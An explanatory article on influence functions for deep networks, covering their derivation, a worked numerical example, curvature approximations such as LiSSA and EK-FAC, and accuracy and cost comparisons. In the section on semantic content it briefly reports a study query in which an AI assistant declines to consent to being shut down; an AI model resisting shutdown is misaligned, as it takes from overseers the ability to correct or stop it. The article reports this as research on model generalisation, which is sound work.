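# Influence functions in deep networks: tracing predictions to training examples, and what the examples reveal about semantic content

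## What does it mean to say that a training example drives a prediction?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. It is one method of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. Statisticians had developed the idea by the 1970s to find data points that distort an average or a fitted line, and machine learning researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017. They use it to look for mislabelled data and to estimate which documents contributed to a language model's answer. Some also treat the top-ranked examples as evidence about what a network has learned to recognise.

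### How examples become parameters

A small network might sort colour photographs into ten classes, including cars, trucks, ships and dogs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels by 32. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives each photograph as 3,072 numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. A network this small might have a million parameters. The last layer produces a probability for each class.

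Training sets the parameters, starting from random values. It needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a labelled photograph the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the network puts 80 per cent on "car" for a picture of a car, the loss is 0.22; if it puts 10 per cent there, the loss is 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

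new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of photographs, and training goes through the whole collection many times. So each photograph shifts the parameters a little each time it appears in a batch, adding to the shifts from earlier photographs. Only the parameters remain at the end, none of them corresponds to photograph 31,407, and nobody can tell by looking at them which photographs are responsible for the 80 per cent on "car".

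The numbers that a network's layers produce for an input are its activations, and the activations that encode the input are the network's representation of it. The small classifier might have 256 activations per photograph in the layer just before the output. The last layer uses only those 256 numbers, so two photographs with nearly the same 256 numbers get nearly the same class probabilities, however much their pixels differ.

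### Influence as a counterfactual

Suppose the trained classifier sees a new photograph of a blue car and assigns "car" a probability of 80 per cent. A test input together with the output to be explained is called a query. To say that a training photograph drives this prediction is to claim that a hypothetical network, trained without that photograph, would have given a different output. Koh and Liang (2017) posed the question in this form in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and also asked how the prediction would change if the training example stayed but its values changed slightly.

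Leave-one-out retraining answers the question directly. One removes the photograph, trains again on the other 49,999 and compares the two networks on the query. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) define the leave-one-out influence as

influence = (query loss without the example) − (query loss with the example)

If the probability of "car" falls from 80 to 74 per cent without the photograph, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.30. The photograph's influence is therefore +0.08, and the positive score means that training on it lowered the query's loss. An example that raised the loss gets a negative score. For instance, removing a picture of a blue car mislabelled "truck" might raise the probability to 82 per cent and reduce the loss to 0.20, giving that picture an influence of about −0.02.

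Removing a photograph from the training set is an extreme case of changing its weight. Training minimises the average loss, so each photograph has a weight of 1/50,000. Removing one reduces its weight to zero, and adding a second copy roughly doubles it. An influence function measures how fast the query's loss changes as the weight begins to move from its normal value. Multiplying that rate by 1/50,000 gives an estimate, without retraining the model, of the effect of removal.

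Removing training examples and reweighting them can produce different influence rankings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found this using logistic regression on pictures of clothing, a model simple enough that they could compute both effects accurately. Replacing the query's loss with the raw score for a class also changed the ranking considerably. Because approximation error did not cause these differences, they argue that an influence claim is incomplete unless it specifies the behaviour to be explained, the change to the data and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model.

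The word "drives" can also suggest that one example produced the prediction alone. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 photographs of cars, and removing any one of them usually matters little. If two photographs are nearly identical, both may score close to zero because removing either leaves the other in place, even though removing the pair would change the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an example's content was unimportant.

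### The cost of leaving one out

Scoring a whole training set this way takes one training run on the full data and one more for each example left out. For CIFAR-10 that makes 50,001 runs, which would take a single machine about 347 days at ten minutes each. The ImageNet challenge dataset has 1.2 million training images, so at a day per run it would take nearly 3,300 years. The runs are independent, so many machines can share them, but the total computation stays the same. This method is not feasible for language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scored samples of about five million sentences, and each sentence would have needed its own retrained model.

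Two training runs on identical data also give somewhat different networks, because the starting values and the order of the batches differ, and this variation can be larger than the effect of omitting one photograph. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error slowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With ten runs per omitted photograph, the small classifier would need nine and a half years of training on the same machine.

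Some retraining methods need less computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe one by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who trained 4,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each photograph, the method compares the average query loss of the networks trained with it to the average for those trained without it, so every run provides information about all 50,000 photographs. The result measures an example's average effect across networks trained by the same procedure, rather than its effect on one particular network. Training a large model 4,000 times would still take far too much computation.

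Influence functions need only the network that has already been trained. To check their estimates, researchers retrain it to measure the actual effects of a modest number of examples, then compare these with the estimates, usually using Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimated and actual effects follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman correlation does the same with the ranks of the effects, so it reaches 1 whenever the estimates put the examples in the right order, even if the sizes of the estimates are wrong. Researchers disagree about how high either correlation gets for deep networks.

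### What a saliency map leaves out

A more familiar explanation of an image classifier's output is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect that output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of one image, keep the largest absolute value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and display the result as a picture. This takes a single backward pass. For the blue car, the map might be bright around the wheels.

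The parameters stay fixed throughout that calculation, so the map doesn't show where the network's response to wheels came from. An influence score keeps the query fixed and varies the training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify saliency maps as feature attribution and influence scores as data attribution, and argue that the two differ in perspective more than in technique. One can test a patch of an image by covering it with a grey square and running the network again. Leave-one-out retraining similarly tests a training example by removing it and training the network again. The two methods have different practical uses. If the classifier mistakes a car for a truck, a saliency map shows which part of the car affected the score, while a list of influential examples may include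 mislabelled photographs that somebody can correct.

Neither saliency maps nor influence functions show the network's internal computation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a saliency map can highlight a region without revealing how the network represents it from layer to layer. They also do not generally count training data attribution as a method for studying internal mechanisms. Any conclusion about a network's representations drawn from influential examples is therefore an inference.

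### From outliers to neural networks

The mathematics comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, a rule that turns data into a number. The average is the simplest example. Giving one income slightly more weight pulls the average towards it in proportion to its distance from the average, so a large enough income can move the average by any amount, but its effect on the median is limited.

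Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a regression fit. Hammoudeh and Lowd show how a single point can distort a fit. In their example, every point follows the line y = 2x except one at x = 5, where y is 1.2 instead of 10. A least-squares fit to all of them predicts every point badly. Work on such diagnostics did not merge easily with work on robust estimation. Cook (1986) granted that Hampel's influence curve had helped in designing robust estimators, but suspected that it hindered diagnostics that delete or reweight cases more than it helped them.

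Statisticians had mostly used the method to find points that could distort a fit. Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning and used it to find the training points that explained a prediction. The classical derivation assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and parameters at its lowest point. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, but Koh and Liang argued from experiments that the scores are still informative. Six years later, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

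### Semantic content and surface overlap

How we interpret a list of influential examples depends heavily on the kind of similarity we find in it. Semantic content means the properties people would use to describe an example, such as the object in a picture or the claim in a sentence. Surface overlap is similarity in pixel statistics, wording or format. Pictures of a blue car and a blue ship, each against the sky, have similar colours in similar places. A red car seen from behind may share almost no pixel values with the blue car, but people would still group the two cars together.

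Grosse and colleagues found both kinds of similarity for a single query, in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the query but were largely unrelated to it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the query but had a common theme, the wish to keep living or operating. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

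In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) used influential training images to compare the representations of two image models. The natural model was first trained in the ordinary way, and the robust model was first trained on images altered to raise its loss. They then trained the later layers of both on the same CIFAR-10 photographs. For a test picture of a blue car, the most influential training image was a similar blue car for the robust model and a red truck for the natural model. From this and from counts of how often influential images had the same label as the test image, they inferred that the robust model's representations hold more "human-identifiable semantic information".

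If a network's influential examples resemble the query in ways that people recognise, does the network encode those similarities? Researchers usually test for encoding more directly by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. Influence scores measure each training example's effect on the loss, and a person then has to judge what the highest-scoring examples have in common with the query.

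The person may pick the wrong shared feature, since two blue cars share a colour as well as a category. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a feature that merely occurs alongside the property of interest. If most photographs of cars include grey road, a network that responds to the road will also have cars among its influential examples. The person may also see no shared feature when there is one. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and they add that it need not have a natural human description. A list that looks like a jumble may therefore share a concept that people have no word for.

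## How is the influence of one training example calculated?

Influence functions rank training examples by giving each one an influence score. The score combines the gradient of the query's loss, the gradient of the training example's loss and the curvature of the average training loss. The formula is derived from how the parameters that minimize the training loss change when one example is given slightly more weight.

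### From extra weight to a score

Write θ for the full list of parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Training looks for the θ that minimises R. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Call the new minimum θ(ε). Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, 1/n adds a second copy of z, and −1/n removes it.

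At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. With ∇ standing for the gradient,

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left side must stay at zero as ε moves away from 0. Two effects have to cancel. The extra weight adds the gradient of z's loss, g_z, in proportion to ε. The parameters also move, which changes the gradient of the average loss. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of R, gives the size of that change: multiplying H by a small parameter move gives the resulting change in the gradient. At ε = 0, therefore,

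H (dθ/dε) + g_z = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z

The inverse matrix H⁻¹ maps a change in the gradient to the change in parameters that would produce it.

The chain rule then carries the result over to the query. The query's loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient, g_q, multiplied entry by entry with the parameter movement and added up. Extra weight on z therefore changes the query's loss at the rate −g_q · H⁻¹ g_z. Removing z means ε = −1/n, which gives

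change in query loss on removal ≈ (1/n) × influence score, where influence score = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) derive the same expression by reducing the weight on z instead of increasing it.

As with leave-one-out influence, a positive score means that the example helps, and a negative score means that it harms. *RelatIF* (2020), which proposes a variant of the score, uses the same sign, but other papers differ. Koh and Liang define influence as the rate at which the query's loss rises when z gains weight, so their helpful examples have negative values, and they flip the sign in their plots. Grosse and colleagues also keep the minus sign, but they allow any measurable quantity in place of the query's loss. A positive score then means that extra weight on the example raises that quantity, which is good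 if it is the probability of the right answer and bad if it is a loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, sum the Hessian over the examples instead of averaging it, which includes the factor 1/n in the score.

The formula is similar to the one for a spring, where the distance moved is the force divided by the stiffness. The training gradient is the force that z exerts on the parameters when it gains weight, and the Hessian is the stiffness. If the average loss rises steeply in some direction, the rest of the data resists movement in that direction, so the same force moves the parameters less. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the inverse curvature as shrinking movement in directions where small changes would strongly alter the model's predictions. The query gradient, g_q, then measures how much of the movement matters for the query. If the movement is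 at right angles to g_q, the score is zero however far the parameters move.

### A worked example with four numbers

In a simple example, the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has one parameter, θ, which is its guess for every number. The loss on a number x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4.

The gradient for x is θ − x, which is −6 for the 10. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H and its inverse are both 1. Extra weight on the 10 therefore raises θ at a rate of 6, the distance from the 10 to the mean. This matches the general formula in Rousseeuw's (2019) lecture slides *Robust Statistics*. Removing the 10 should shift θ by 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

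For a query at 3, the gradient is 4 − 3 = 1, so the score of the 10 is 1 × 1 × (−6) = −6, and the predicted change in the query's loss is −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is 0, because the guess moves from 4 to 2, and both are 1 away from the query.

| Number removed | Gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.89 |
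| 3 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| 10 | −6 | −6 | −1.50 | 0 |

The query's loss starts at 0.5, so the predicted change from removing the 10 would take it to −1, which is impossible for a squared error. The prediction is wrong because it approximates two curves with straight lines. The first curve is the exact minimum when the 10 gets extra weight ε, which is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope is 6 at ε = 0 but about 10.7 at ε = −1/4, where the 10 is fully removed. The second curve is the query's loss, which falls as θ moves from 4 to 3 but rises again as θ moves from 3 to 2.

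Even so, the scores rank the four numbers correctly, so their Spearman correlation with the true effects is 1. The training example 1 has a higher score than the 3, even though the query is itself a 3, because the guess of 4 is too high and the 1 lowers it more than the 3 does.

If we copy every number 100 times, the mean is still 4 and the score of a single 10 is still −6, but n is now 400. The formula predicts that removing one 10 will change the query's loss by −6/400 = −0.015. Actually removing it moves the mean to 1,590/399, or about 3.985, and changes the loss by about −0.0149. The prediction is close because one 10 is now a four-hundredth of the data instead of a quarter, and over such a short distance a curve and its tangent are almost the same.

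A large dataset doesn't make the estimate accurate if a large share of the data is removed at once. The predicted changes for all hundred 10s again add up to −1.5, while the true change is again 0.

### Why the formula tends to underestimate

The formula predicted too small a shift in the mean because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Removing the 10 also removes its share of the curvature, so the remaining numbers resist the move less than the formula assumes. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact correction for linear regression:

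true shift = predicted shift / (1 − leverage)

An example's leverage is how much the model's prediction for it changes when its target value changes by one. For a mean of n numbers, the leverage is 1/n, so with four numbers the corrected shift is −1.5/(1 − 1/4) = −2. With 400 numbers, the correction only changes the shift from −0.015 to −0.01504.

In most datasets, leverage varies between examples, so the errors can change the ranking of the examples as well as the sizes of their estimated influences. Hu and colleagues constructed a regression in which the influence function ranked one point first, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changed the test prediction most. They conclude that estimates can correlate highly with the true effects overall and still be wrong for the most extreme examples, which are the ones people usually look at.

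Rubinstein and Hopkins extended the correction to other models by recomputing the Hessian without each example. They tested it with logistic regression on five classification tasks involving images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data at a time. The standard formula typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the corrected version closely matched them. On film reviews, the two versions agreed when there were many more examples than parameters, but the standard one became less accurate as the number of examples fell.

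Classical theory says that leave-one-out effects converge to influence functions as the number of examples grows, but *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) treats models with about as many parameters as examples as a separate problem. This distinction matters for neural networks because even the small CIFAR-10 classifier has twenty parameters per training photograph.

### High losses and rare directions

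Koh and Liang took the formula apart using logistic regression, a classifier that gives each input feature one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Theirs distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Let x be an image's pixel values, y its label (+1 for a 7 and −1 for a 1) and p the probability that the model puts on the correct label. The gradient of an image's loss is −(1 − p) y x, so the score of training image z for query q is

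y_q y_z × (1 − p_q) × (1 − p_z) × (x_q · H⁻¹ x_z)

The factor 1 − p_z gives more influence to images that the model gets wrong. It is 0.01 for a clear 7 that the model labels correctly with 99 per cent probability, but 0.90, ninety times as large, for a mislabelled image whose given label the model assigns only 10 per cent. When Koh and Liang left this factor out, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images, including some that should have had almost none. A few outliers can therefore dominate the parameters, and a list of influential examples may contain odd or mislabelled images simply because the model fits them badly.

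The inverse Hessian gives more influence to images with unusual features. In logistic regression, H is an average over the training images of p(1 − p) times the products of their pixel values. Suppose half of the images have ink in one pixel and only one in 200 has ink in another. If the images are otherwise alike, the curvature for the second pixel's weight is about a hundredth of the curvature for the first. The same gradient then moves that weight about a hundred times as far, because the weight affects the loss on few other images. The effect on the query is still small unless the query's gradient also involves that weight.

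Without the inverse Hessian, the score depends on the dot product of the two images, x_q · x_z. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product isn't either, and every training 7 appears to help a query 7 while every 1 appears to harm it. Koh and Liang found instead that many harmful images had the same label as the query.

A two-pixel example shows how a training 7 can worsen the prediction for another 7. Suppose that most images have ink in both pixels or in neither, and that one training 7 has ink only in the second. Counting that 7 more heavily in training raises the model's weight on the second pixel. The weight on the first pixel then has to fall to keep the predictions on the other images roughly the same. As a result, a query 7 with ink only in the first pixel gets a lower probability of being a 7. The inverse Hessian captures this trade-off because it depends on which features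 occur together in the rest of the data.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a loss that has second derivatives and a single minimum, and training must have reached that minimum. Koh and Liang assume that the average loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so H has an inverse. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly as the weight changes, so dθ/dε exists.

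This calculation fails when the loss has no unique minimum. If the guess for the four numbers is the sum of two parameters, a + b, every pair that adds up to 4 fits equally well. The loss is flat along that line of pairs, so H has no inverse and the minimum has no single new location.

Smoothness matters because the Hessian consists of second derivatives. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use for classification, is made of two straight lines that meet at a kink. Its second derivative is zero on both sides, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. Koh and Liang found that influence functions overestimated the effects of removal with this loss, and fixed this by calculating the scores with a slightly rounded version of it.

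If training stops early, the gradient of the average loss isn't zero. If it had stopped at θ = 4.4 in the example with four numbers, continuing to train after removing the 10 would also correct the leftover error of 0.4, which has nothing to do with the 10. Bae and colleagues regard this extra training as a nuisance when the aim is to measure one example's effect. Deep networks usually have many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them, so the derivation alone cannot guarantee that their influence scores match the results of retraining.

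## How can influence be computed for networks with billions of parameters?

The formula g_q · H⁻¹ g_z is very hard to compute in a large network, partly because the Hessian H has one row and one column for every parameter. A classifier with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. At four bytes each, they fill 4 terabytes, and inverting the matrix takes roughly a million cubed, or 10¹⁸, operations. For a language model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far more than any computer can store.

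The other demanding computation is g_z, which requires a separate pass through the network for every training example. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, and would have to be repeated for each new query. Storing the gradients for reuse is also hard. According to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026), the gradient of a single example takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

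The product H⁻¹ g_q is the same for every training example, so computing it once per query and then taking its dot product with each training gradient saves a lot of computation.

### Solving for the inverse in small steps

The product x = H⁻¹ g_q solves the equation Hx = g_q. Iterative solvers find x without building H, because they only multiply H by one vector at a time. Each Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector, and it takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

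The method of conjugate gradients starts with a guess for x, computes the gap between Hx and g_q, and adjusts x to shrink it. Each new direction is chosen so that the step doesn't undo earlier progress. Every Hessian-vector product must cover the full training set, so Grosse and colleagues describe the method as uncommon for neural networks.

Koh and Liang found an algorithm called LiSSA more practical, because each step can use a small random batch. It starts with r₀ = g_q and repeats

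r_j = g_q + r_{j−1} − α H r_{j−1}

where α is a small constant. After enough steps, α r_j is close to H⁻¹ g_q. With one parameter, a curvature of 4, a query gradient of 1 and α = 0.1, the values of r are 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and so on, settling at 2.5. Multiplying by α gives 0.25, which is indeed 1/4.

The direction with the largest curvature limits the size of α. If that curvature is 10, α should be at most 0.1, or the steps may overshoot. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the right answer is 100, but LiSSA reaches only 9.6 after 100 steps and 63 after 1,000. Flat directions count most in an influence score, and stopping early underestimates their contribution. Accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the whole process must be repeated for each query.

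### Replacing the Hessian with something invertible

These solvers also need the loss to curve upwards in every direction. In a deep network, some directions are flat and others curve downwards. The LiSSA values grow without limit along the directions that curve downwards, so researchers usually replace H with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix, G + λI.

The loss depends on the network's outputs, which depend on its parameters, and both relationships can be nonlinear. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. The usual classification loss is convex in the outputs, so G never has negative curvature. The curvature that G omits approaches zero when the network fits every training example almost perfectly, as Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter*, but it can be large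 early in training.

Damping adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, including the flat ones, so the curvature matrix has an inverse. With λ = 0.1, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 gets a weight of 1/0.11, or about 9, instead of 100. If λ is much larger than the curvatures, all directions get nearly the same weight and the score is little more than a dot product of two gradients. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in tracing facts to their sources. At a damping of 10⁻⁴, influence functions did about as well as the dot product, and at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ the paper's version of them did better. Damping also changes what the scores estimate, from the effect of full retraining to a more local quantity, the proximal Bregman response function.

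### K-FAC and EK-FAC for one layer

Even a single linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix, G, has a trillion entries. Researchers used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) to speed up training before they applied it to influence. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one matrix per layer, and then uses the simple form of a layer's gradient.

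Let a_j be the activation at input j, and δ_i the rate at which the loss changes with output i. The weight joining them has the gradient δ_i × a_j, so 2,000 numbers determine all million entries of the gradient. The curvature that links this weight to the one joining input l to output k is the average of δ_i a_j δ_k a_l over the data. K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages:

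average(δ_i δ_k a_j a_l) ≈ average(δ_i δ_k) × average(a_j a_l)

The averages on the right fill two tables of 1,000 by 1,000, called S for the outputs and A for the inputs. Together they have two million entries and take up 8 megabytes instead of 4 terabytes. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Run training inputs through the network. For each one, draw a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities and compute the gradient for that label. (The real labels would give a different matrix with worse properties.)
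2. Record the activations and output gradients at the layer, and average their products to get A and S.
3. Invert A and S, which takes about a billion operations each.
4. Arrange the layer's part of the query gradient as a 1,000 by 1,000 table V, and compute S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

The last step multiplies the query gradient by the inverse curvature. Only this step depends on the query, so the earlier steps need to run only once per model.

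K-FAC is exact if a layer's activations and output gradients are independent. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its activation and output gradient are each 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is 1/2 if both are 1 on the same examples and 0 if they are never 1 together, but K-FAC gives 1/4 in both cases.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, fixes this error. The eigenvectors of A and S are the directions that each matrix only stretches, and pairing each eigenvector of A with each of S gives a million perpendicular directions in the layer's weight space. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of two stretching factors. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one by averaging the squared size of the sampled gradients in that direction. This requires another pass over the data and storing a million more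 numbers, for a total of three million for the layer. Damping then simply adds λ to each measured curvature. EK-FAC gets both answers right in the one-weight example, but in a larger layer the directions may be wrong, and EK-FAC can't correct them.

A text's gradient is the sum of one term for each of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Grosse and colleagues computed A and S as if the tokens were independent, then measured the corrected curvatures with the full gradient of each text. They covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. EK-FAC still needs a lot of memory. Bao and colleagues calculate that for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, it stores 5.25 times as many numbers as the layer has weights.

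### What the curvature approximations cost in accuracy

Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy influence scores lose at each step of approximation from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. To make the exact Hessian feasible, they used small networks trained on 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they chose 100 random halves of the training data and retrained on each half 50 times. They then computed the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the Spearman correlation between the effects the influence scores predict for each subset and the effects of actually retraining on it.

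Better curvature estimates consistently gave better scores. The exact Hessian and Gauss-Newton scored highest, followed by Gauss-Newton without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows each step's share of the total drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC for an eight-layer network.

| Approximation | 10 passes over the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
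| Hessian → Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Separate layers → EK-FAC | −2% (a slight gain) | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC → K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The Gauss-Newton approximation caused most of the drop in barely trained networks and little of it in fully trained ones, as the theory predicts. The total drop also shrank with training, so the 47 per cent in the last column is a large share of a small drop. These networks had layers only 16 units wide, and the ranking may differ in transformers, the architecture of most language models. Sindlinger and colleagues, who worked with GPT-2-sized language models, skipped the eigenvalue correction because it hadn't clearly improved their results.

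The speedup is much less ambiguous. Bao and colleagues trained a language model with about 1.6 million parameters and scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries, using conjugate gradients as the reference.

| Method | Spearman correlation with the reference | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | (reference) | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
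| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 5.8 seconds |

At these speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradients by the fifth query. The correlations are harder to interpret because nobody retrained this model. LiSSA and conjugate gradients are both meant to solve for the same inverse, so a correlation of 0.52 between them suggests that at least one stopped well short of the solution. Grosse and colleagues instead compared EK-FAC and LiSSA with the proximal Bregman response, on models with up to 810 million parameters, and found them about equally accurate and both better than the gradient dot product.

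### Making the training gradients cheaper

EK-FAC does not reduce the computation needed for the training gradients, so Grosse and colleagues shared that computation across many queries. They kept compressed query gradients in memory, computed each training gradient once, scored it against all the queries and then discarded it. The compression caused negligible error. However, any query added later requires another pass through the training data.

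Other methods try to shrink gradients enough to store them, and the simplest of these also ignore curvature. TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead estimates influence from the steps taken during training. A training step of size η on example z moves the parameters by −η g_z, so it changes the query's loss by about −η g_q · g_z. TracIn adds up such products over copies of the model saved during training. A variant called gradient similarity needs less computation because it uses only the final model. It amounts to replacing H with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction.

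Random projection compresses a gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, which roughly preserves dot products. This matrix can be very large. Reducing the gradient of a 1,000 by 1,000 layer to 4,096 numbers takes a matrix with about 4 billion entries. A method called LoGRA needs only 128,000 random entries because it shrinks the rows and columns of the gradient separately, to a 64 by 64 table.

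TrackStar, by Tyler Chang and colleagues, uses the same two-sided projection. For each layer, it estimates the curvature by averaging the products of the compressed gradients' entries, then inverts the resulting small matrix. It also scales every gradient to the same length. This prevents a few examples with very large gradients, such as mislabelled ones, from ranking highest for every prediction, but the score no longer estimates the size of an example's effect on the prediction.

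In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress further by approximating each projected table as one column multiplied by one row. A 64 by 64 table then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096, and the space saved allows a larger projection. They compared the methods on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, retraining it on subsets of its data to measure the LDS.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
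|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large version | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 4.0 minutes |
| LoRIF, small version | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Projected gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |

EK-FAC is the most accurate and by far the slowest, because it recomputes the training gradients. LoGRA and the dot product in the last row use projections of the same size, so the fall from 0.31 to 0.06 comes from dropping the curvature.

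Other researchers have found that curvature hardly matters. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites several such results. In one, a method without curvature matched or beat EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter model and ran 20 times faster, but it measured influence on a concept rather than on a single query. Another concerned the removal of unwanted behaviour. A ranking may be good enough for tasks like these and still predict the effects of retraining badly. A poor estimate of the curvature can also give worse results than leaving curvature out. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) looked for 66 toxic examples among 10,000, and plain gradient similarity did far better than DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian.

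Heo and colleagues' method projects a gradient onto directions from EK-FAC, refines those directions using the training gradients, and stores only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit, plus one overall scale per layer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces the storage for each example from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. A million examples would fit on an ordinary disk, although computing their gradients would still take one processor nearly three days.

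On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining nearly as well as uncompressed K-FAC while using less than 1/400 of the storage. Retraining the 32-billion-parameter model was infeasible, so they checked only how closely the method's rankings matched those of EK-FAC. This check can't detect EK-FAC's own errors at that scale.

Kachler and colleagues avoid computing most gradients by training a small text encoder to imitate the rankings that gradient similarity produces. The encoder scores examples 18 to 35 times faster than LoGRA, but its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text that weren't in its training data. The rankings it imitates also don't account for curvature.

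### Searching only part of the data

Researchers have computed influence scores for the largest models studied using fine-tuning data, the comparatively small datasets that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Li and colleagues used LoRIF to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. Pretraining corpora are far larger, and researchers often score only part of them. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens in all, for most of their experiments on models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues sampled sentences from training sets of up to 5.6 billion tokens.

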